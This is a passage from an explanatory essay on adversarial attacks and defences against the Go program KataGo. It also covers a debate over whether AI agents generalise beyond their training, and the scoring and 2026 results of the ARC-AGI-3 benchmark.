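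This is good evidence that KataGo reacts to the loop itself, not just to an odd-looking board, but it doesn't confirm that the network counts liberties twice. Other differences between the two versions of KataGo became pronounced from around layer 21, so the problem may start before layer 26. Wang and colleagues also didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's play improved.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI about later attempts to fix KataGo, suggested that the attacks may instead work by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. This fits the deeper traps used against stronger search. But it can't explain the paired boards, where closing the loop changed KataGo's evaluation without changing which groups could escape. More likely, the network misjudges the loop, and the delay keeps the search from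 correcting the error.

### Beginners, other programs and a human attacker

A member of the team who was new to Go beat the cyclic attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on the online Go server KGS, where it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice level. It was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves by assuming they would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling its opponents better would have helped much.

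KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and beginners can beat the attacker. The attacker must therefore win by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by being a stronger player.

Without further training, the attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

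Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest on KGS at the time. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would normally be almost certain to win. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero with each program set to 100,000 visits per move. Other people later used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

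The weakness is therefore not limited to one network or one memorised sequence of moves. Several people learned to exploit it and did so against different programs, so it is easier to exploit than the plan that won ten games in OpenAI's Arena was to carry out.

One very early version of KataGo became harder to beat as the attacker's training went on. The team's expert found that this version, like human beginners, played many unnecessary defensive moves. Some of these moves happened to save the large group under attack, which at that stage usually wasn't a loop. The early version probably didn't see the danger any better than stronger versions did.

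### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with loops. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when it played with search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions of KataGo. The attacker won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured loops, but made them slightly differently. Its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had partly lost the old attack while learning the new one.

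Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's, which by then had run for longer and included more positions. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

Another attacker found a weakness involving the superko rule rather than loops. Most versions of Go have this rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. Superko forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, even though KataGo had trained with superko rules and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid.

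Wu added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the retrained loop attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used larger, longer loops. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

The second defence resembled AlphaStar's league, where exploiter agents are continually trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against the attacker. Games against the latest attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play. With enough search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker won 42% of its games against the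 final version at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never faced any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when the final version used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the defence did make the final version harder to attack when it searched more. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits, so the defence seems to have made ordinary play somewhat weaker.

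The third defence was a new kind of network. KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from nearby points. If that was why they misjudged large loops, a transformer might do better, because it can directly relate distant parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer through self-play until they judged that, with 32,768 visits, it was about as strong as the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% against it at 65,536 visits.

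This table compares the attacks. The last column gives the total computing power behind each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of what its target's training used:

| Version of KataGo or defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original loops | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023, trained on loops | New loops | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
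| December 2023, trained on loops | New loops | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, trained on loops | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024, trained on loops and gifts | Larger loops | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained loops | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

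(Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost than Wang and colleagues, which is why the original attack appears here as 10% and not 14%.)

An equally good copy of KataGo would win half its games against the original, but training it would take as much compute as training KataGo did. Winning more than half with 9% of that compute is a sign of a specific weakness. The percentage for the transformer is so high because the transformer's own training was short and the attacker's total includes the original attack on KataGo. The extra training needed to beat the transformer used less compute than training the transformer did.

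The transformer result shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an agent that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgements. Kong and colleagues' Connect Four agents had a similar problem. But the transformer experiment didn't compare self-play with another way of training, and a much deeper transformer might still do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two designs in one network, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to loops.

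### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. In May 2024, the KataGo project announced on its training site the first of a series of larger networks, which it expected to be much stronger. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest of the smaller networks because supporting the larger ones would have required extra engineering.

KataGo has since gained transformer networks of its own. They misread complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse games. The announcement doesn't mention loops. Better play in ordinary games is weak evidence that the problem has gone, because KataGo was already superhuman when the original attack beat it.

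It is therefore unclear whether a newly trained attacker could beat today's KataGo. Its resistance to the old attacks wouldn't settle the question, since the May 2024 version resisted those too.

### Did KataGo just need more examples?

Lack of exposure explains part of the failure, since KataGo handled these positions much better after training on them. Loops were very rare in normal play, and a small number of training games that began with loops almost eliminated losses to the original attacker. The gift attack also stopped working after Wu added examples of it.

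KataGo kept losing to new versions of the cyclic attack even after training on earlier ones. The versions differed in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it. A person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop the others.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for failures like this called human robustness. In their definition, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand some of the program's moves to a person with ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if the person could not consistently and deliberately get a much better result, even when the observer picks the best moments. None of the defended programs met this standard, since an amateur could stop the attacks virtually every time.

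This pattern fits local memorisation well. Training on loops helped KataGo with similar loops but didn't give it a dependable way to judge all of them. Some of what it learned did carry over. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the December 2023 version, its attacker made nearly the same shape inside the loop every time, perhaps because fewer shapes still worked.

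Tseng and colleagues think training on enough different attacks might eventually protect KataGo completely. But finding enough attacks is difficult, because their nine rounds used about 18 times as much computing power on attack as on defence. Even if this worked, we might not be able to tell whether KataGo had learned a general rule about loops or had seen enough examples to cover nearly all of them.

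### Does it matter if loops almost never occur?

One reply is that these attacks are weak evidence of how well KataGo plays Go, because ordinary games almost never contain such loops. Although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Someone who uses KataGo to review normal games has little reason to worry about loops.

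That loops are rare is a much weaker reply when the opponent wants to win, because the opponent can try to make them. Wang and colleagues' expert examined ten games that the cyclic attacker had lost, and in every one the attacker had still got KataGo to form a loop or a loop with one stone missing. An opponent can therefore produce these positions almost at will. In four of the ten games, KataGo escaped only because the attacker missed a chance to capture the loop.

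Rarity also makes a weakness harder to find and fix. Go programs have long had trouble with ladders, chases that can run across the whole board. Wu gave KataGo's network the results of a separate program that reads ladders, and he added difficult openings to its training by hand. He could do this because people already knew about those problems. Nobody knew that an opponent could reliably win with loops until a program trained to beat KataGo did it.

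## Are novel situations the decisive test?

KataGo beats professionals in the positions that Go normally produces, and loses to a novice-level attacker in positions with large loops. People who think such losses reveal more about an agent than its wins do usually reason something like this:

1. With enough training data, an agent can become very good at a fixed task, whether or not it can do anything else.
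2. A high score in familiar situations therefore can't show how far the agent's ability reaches.
3. Real use and determined opponents bring unfamiliar situations.
4. So the way to judge an agent is to see how it copes with those.

### Skill that can be bought

The claim about training data comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*. How well a system does at a task depends heavily on what its designers built into it and how much experience they gave it. Chollet argues that with unlimited amounts of either, experimenters can "buy" any level of skill, and the score then hides how well the system generalises. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills instead. OpenAI gave OpenAI Five both experience, through 45,000 years of self-play, and built-in knowledge, through hand-written rules for buying items.

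The CoinRun agents' scores on familiar levels were a poor guide to how well they handled new ones. Agents trained on 100 levels scored slightly higher on their training levels than agents trained on 16,000 did on theirs, but they did far worse than the other group on new levels.

But both kinds of agent had high scores in training, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent's ability is narrow, either. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, goes further in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributing AI's superhuman results at Go to "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts". That claim is too strong, because a program that only retrieved stored moves couldn't cope with the new positions that come up in almost every game of Go.

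### Imitating the results of reasoning

The blogger orthonormal made a stronger claim, that AlphaStar's kind of training could never produce genuine causal reasoning. A person might think, "If I did X, they could do Y, so I'd better do X′." In AlphaStar's league, agents that did X lost to agents that did Y, and agents that did X′ took their place. The surviving policy also plays X′, but only because training weeded out the alternatives. Orthonormal thought that using this process to explore as many strategies as humans do would take more computing power than even DeepMind could supply.

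In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked what "genuine causal reasoning" meant. He saw it as one more type of computation, which training could eventually find if the network was large enough. He guessed that matching a human might take between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters.

Christiano's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely through self-play. Its network can play without search by choosing the move it rates highest, and it plays this way about as well as the professional Fan Hui. It also plays well in positions that never came up in training. Christiano asked what separates this from the kind of reasoning that orthonormal thought was missing.

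Orthonormal replied that AlphaGo Zero's relatives had a built-in search procedure, so the network only had to judge positions, and that StarCraft has too many possible actions for such a search. Another reader pointed out that hidden information also rules out the standard form of search. Christiano answered that he meant the network on its own. He said the search only produced the examples the network learned from, and he would have bet that training without any search could get similar results with less than ten times the computing power.

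Another commenter thought the search in training made the difference, because it lets the network learn from lines of play that the program explored in search but never played, and so respond sensibly to situations that are rare but easy to analyse. The commenter's example was crude tricks that serious players never try because serious opponents would punish them. Christiano agreed that copying human games teaches an agent only about the kinds of situation that arise in them. But he noted that AlphaGo Zero's network trained only on positions from games it had played, and he thought search mainly made its training faster and more stable.

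About three years later, researchers discovered the cyclic attack on KataGo. It counts against the idea that search in training protects against simple tricks, because KataGo trained with search and still lost to one. Self-play rarely produced loops of stones for the search to examine, and the search relied on the same network that misjudged them. The attack also weakens Christiano's example a little, because a network can play well in most new positions and still have a large blind spot.

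Orthonormal's best evidence was AlphaStar's poor building placement, where any single choice brings little reward. Orthonormal noted that evolution has a similar limit, since it produced the eye through small steps that each helped, but left a blind spot. Another reader pointed out that evolution also produced human beings, who reason about causes. By then orthonormal had conceded that reinforcement learning might get there in principle, and was arguing that it would take too many resources to be practical. So the word "never" in the original post is hard to defend, but the objection about resources still stands.

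Later that month DeepMind published MuZero, which learns a model of how a game responds to its actions and uses it to look ahead. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. That looks a lot like learning to reason about the consequences of possible actions, at least in games where search is practical.

Unfamiliar situations are the right place to look for the difference that orthonormal describes, but failing there doesn't show that an agent can't reason about consequences. KataGo explicitly searches through moves and replies, and it still lost to the cyclic attack.

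### How much novelty is fair?

Every agent and every person fails if the situation is strange enough. A test that requires handling every possible situation can't distinguish between agents, because none would pass. Some failures also aren't the agent's fault, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin.

A useful test therefore has to specify the kind and amount of novelty, and there should be some reason to think a good player could cope. There is such a reason for the Amidar boards with filled-in segments, because an agent that trained on them did well, and for loops in Go, because amateurs can deal with them. The random chess boards on which language models broke the rules are a fair test of whether the models know the rules, but a less fair test of strategy, since nobody has much experience playing such positions well.

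### Is broad training enough?

If enough training can produce any level of skill, as Chollet argues, then the trained agent really does have that skill, which is also awkward for his side. A user who only wants an agent for CoinRun's generated levels has no reason to care whether one that trained on 16,000 of them understands them in some deeper sense.

This works as long as the situations stay within what training covered. That is hard to guarantee against opponents, who can choose which situations to create, as KataGo's attackers did with loops of stones.

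The underlying disagreement is often about whether average or worst-case performance matters. Let $w(o)$ be an agent's win rate against opponent $o$, and $p(o)$ the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

$$\text{average} = \sum_o p(o)\,w(o), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_o w(o).$$

Suppose an agent always loses to opponents who know a certain plan and wins 99% of its games against everyone else. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the plan, the agent wins 98.9% of its games overall. If the plan spreads to half of its opponents, that figure falls to 49.5%, although the agent hasn't changed and its worst-case win rate is zero in both cases.

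An agent's average performance is the wrong measure if people can profit from beating it and can tell each other how. OpenAI Five's 99% win rate in the Arena is such an average, taken over the teams that happened to play.

### A learning human against a frozen agent

N0tail expected OG to beat OpenAI Five very reliably if they could play 50 games. He thought the agent had weaknesses in how it dealt with vision, meaning what each team can see of the map. His prediction combines two abilities, so it is not only about how badly OpenAI Five handled new situations.

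Generalisation is how well a player responds to something new the first time, and adaptation is how quickly the player improves after that. By the 50th game, OG would have known what happened in the previous 49. OpenAI Five chose its actions using the history of the current game, but it started every game with no history, and OpenAI had also switched off learning in the Arena. If OG had won 45 of the 50 games, that would have shown that the agent had a weakness that people could find and the agent couldn't correct between games. It wouldn't have shown that OpenAI Five generalised worse than OG, because OG might also have handled the agent's unusual play badly at first.

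Switching learning back on would hardly have helped, because another 50 games would have added very little to the agent's experience. The agent's real disadvantage in such a series was that it needed far more examples than people do to learn.

One can test generalisation and adaptation separately. A test of generalisation would measure how the agent does the first time an opponent tries a strategy, and would include only people who haven't played the agent before. AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games came fairly close to this, although opponents rarely tried very strange strategies. A test of adaptation would give both sides the same number of games and let both learn from them. A long series against a frozen agent is still useful for finding weaknesses, and it is realistic if users will get a frozen agent, but it doesn't measure generalisation alone.

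N0tail's prediction also remains untested. We can't judge it from Mithraaaa's long series against the Generals.io agent, because Dota 2 is a much more complicated game and might give people more weaknesses to find.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's foundation built ARC-AGI-3 specifically to test adaptation. The test gives players small games they have never seen, without explaining the rules or the goal. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on its previous competition, the foundation hoped the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

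Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as a green light for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things can bounce, and a shape has an inside and an outside. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, while later levels combine what the player has learned.

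The designers also needed a way to decide whether two games were really different. They asked whether one program could solve both games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a rough measure of novelty, but it doesn't depend on how alike the games look.

The 110 private games were designed to differ from the 25 public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation's earlier puzzles had become easier to prepare for. A laboratory can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, until the model hardly needs to adapt to a new puzzle. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or named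 the test.

#### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including the ones spent working out the rules. For each level, let $h$ be the human baseline, roughly the number of actions that the middle person needed among those who completed it. If an AI system completes the level in $a$ actions, it scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

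A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the foundation stops a run at five times the median human count. (The paper's formula puts the square outside the minimum, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the limit. So does *VISTA* (2026), which describes visual software for playing these games.)

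Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an unfinished level scores zero. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and gets no further. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 25\%.$$

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which would be 40% here, so speed on easy levels can't make up for missing the hard ones.

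At the launch in March 2026, people could solve 100% of the games and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, but these figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level, and the foundation revised or rejected games that failed this check. An average person would not score 100%. The models still did very badly. In a five-level game, matching the baseline on the tutorial alone earns 6.7%, so a score of 0.5% is like doing that in one game out of 13 and scoring nothing in the rest.

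#### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose very quickly after that. These figures come from the foundation, from the news site The Decoder and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Released | Standard set-up | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before March 2026 launch | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
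| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

(Reports in November gave 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. ARC Prize also lists it at 97.72% in a results table, presumably with an adapter, since the table's figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapter score.)

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up adds an adapter that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these two changes let GPT-5.6 Sol solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it leaves out provider-specific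 settings to keep comparisons fair.

Constantin (2026) draws a sceptical conclusion in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. The criticism would be right if the harness contained hints about the games, and some harnesses do help in that way. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

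An adapter that preserves the model's own reasoning is different, because it adds no knowledge of the game. The people in the foundation's tests didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move either. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, but the adapter scores better show whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game at all. The results for GPT-6 Astra fit this reading. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model's standard score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% as it reasoned more before each move, while its adapter score was at least 98.4% at medium effort and above. In the standard set-up, the model seems to have spent much of its effort relearning what it had already worked out.

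ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This was presumably with the adapter, because a system that efficient would score far more than 62.7%. The model wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

### What this says about agents trained on one game

General models can now learn the rules and goal of a small unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people do. This is strong evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat what worked in situations close to their training. But Chollet himself cautions that outsiders don't know how many similar games the laboratories used in training. Systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can also do well on private games. Tufa Labs, the winner of the foundation's 2026 competition, scored 72.56% with such a system, according to Faisal. So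 a high score doesn't always mean that a system would adapt equally well to something unlike these games.

None of this settles what OpenAI Five or AlphaStar learned. A general model has trained on an enormous range of text, code and problems, while AlphaStar trained on StarCraft II, so the model's success can't show that AlphaStar had a dependable defence against cannon rushes. AlphaStar couldn't play an ARC-AGI-3 game because its network accepts only StarCraft observations, and that isn't evidence of how it plays StarCraft.

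The test also rewards learning during the game, whereas the dispute about single-game agents is mostly about whether a frozen policy responds well the first time it meets a new situation. A general model's parameters are also frozen during the test, but it can keep a long record of what it has tried and reason about it. The gap between 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much depends on that record. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had some memory within a game, but nobody trained them to work out new rules from it.

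GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 100% on the private games used to test it. No game can score above 100%, so even its worst result was essentially perfect. That is impressive, but it covers only a fixed set of games. Those games also had no opponents, so nobody studied the model's habits and came back with a plan to beat it, as the attackers did with KataGo.

Even for a general model, success with one kind of novelty doesn't guarantee success with another. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter but failed nearly all its attempts at retrograde chess problems. Those problems are hard, and they give the model nothing to experiment with, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 it could try a move and see what happened.
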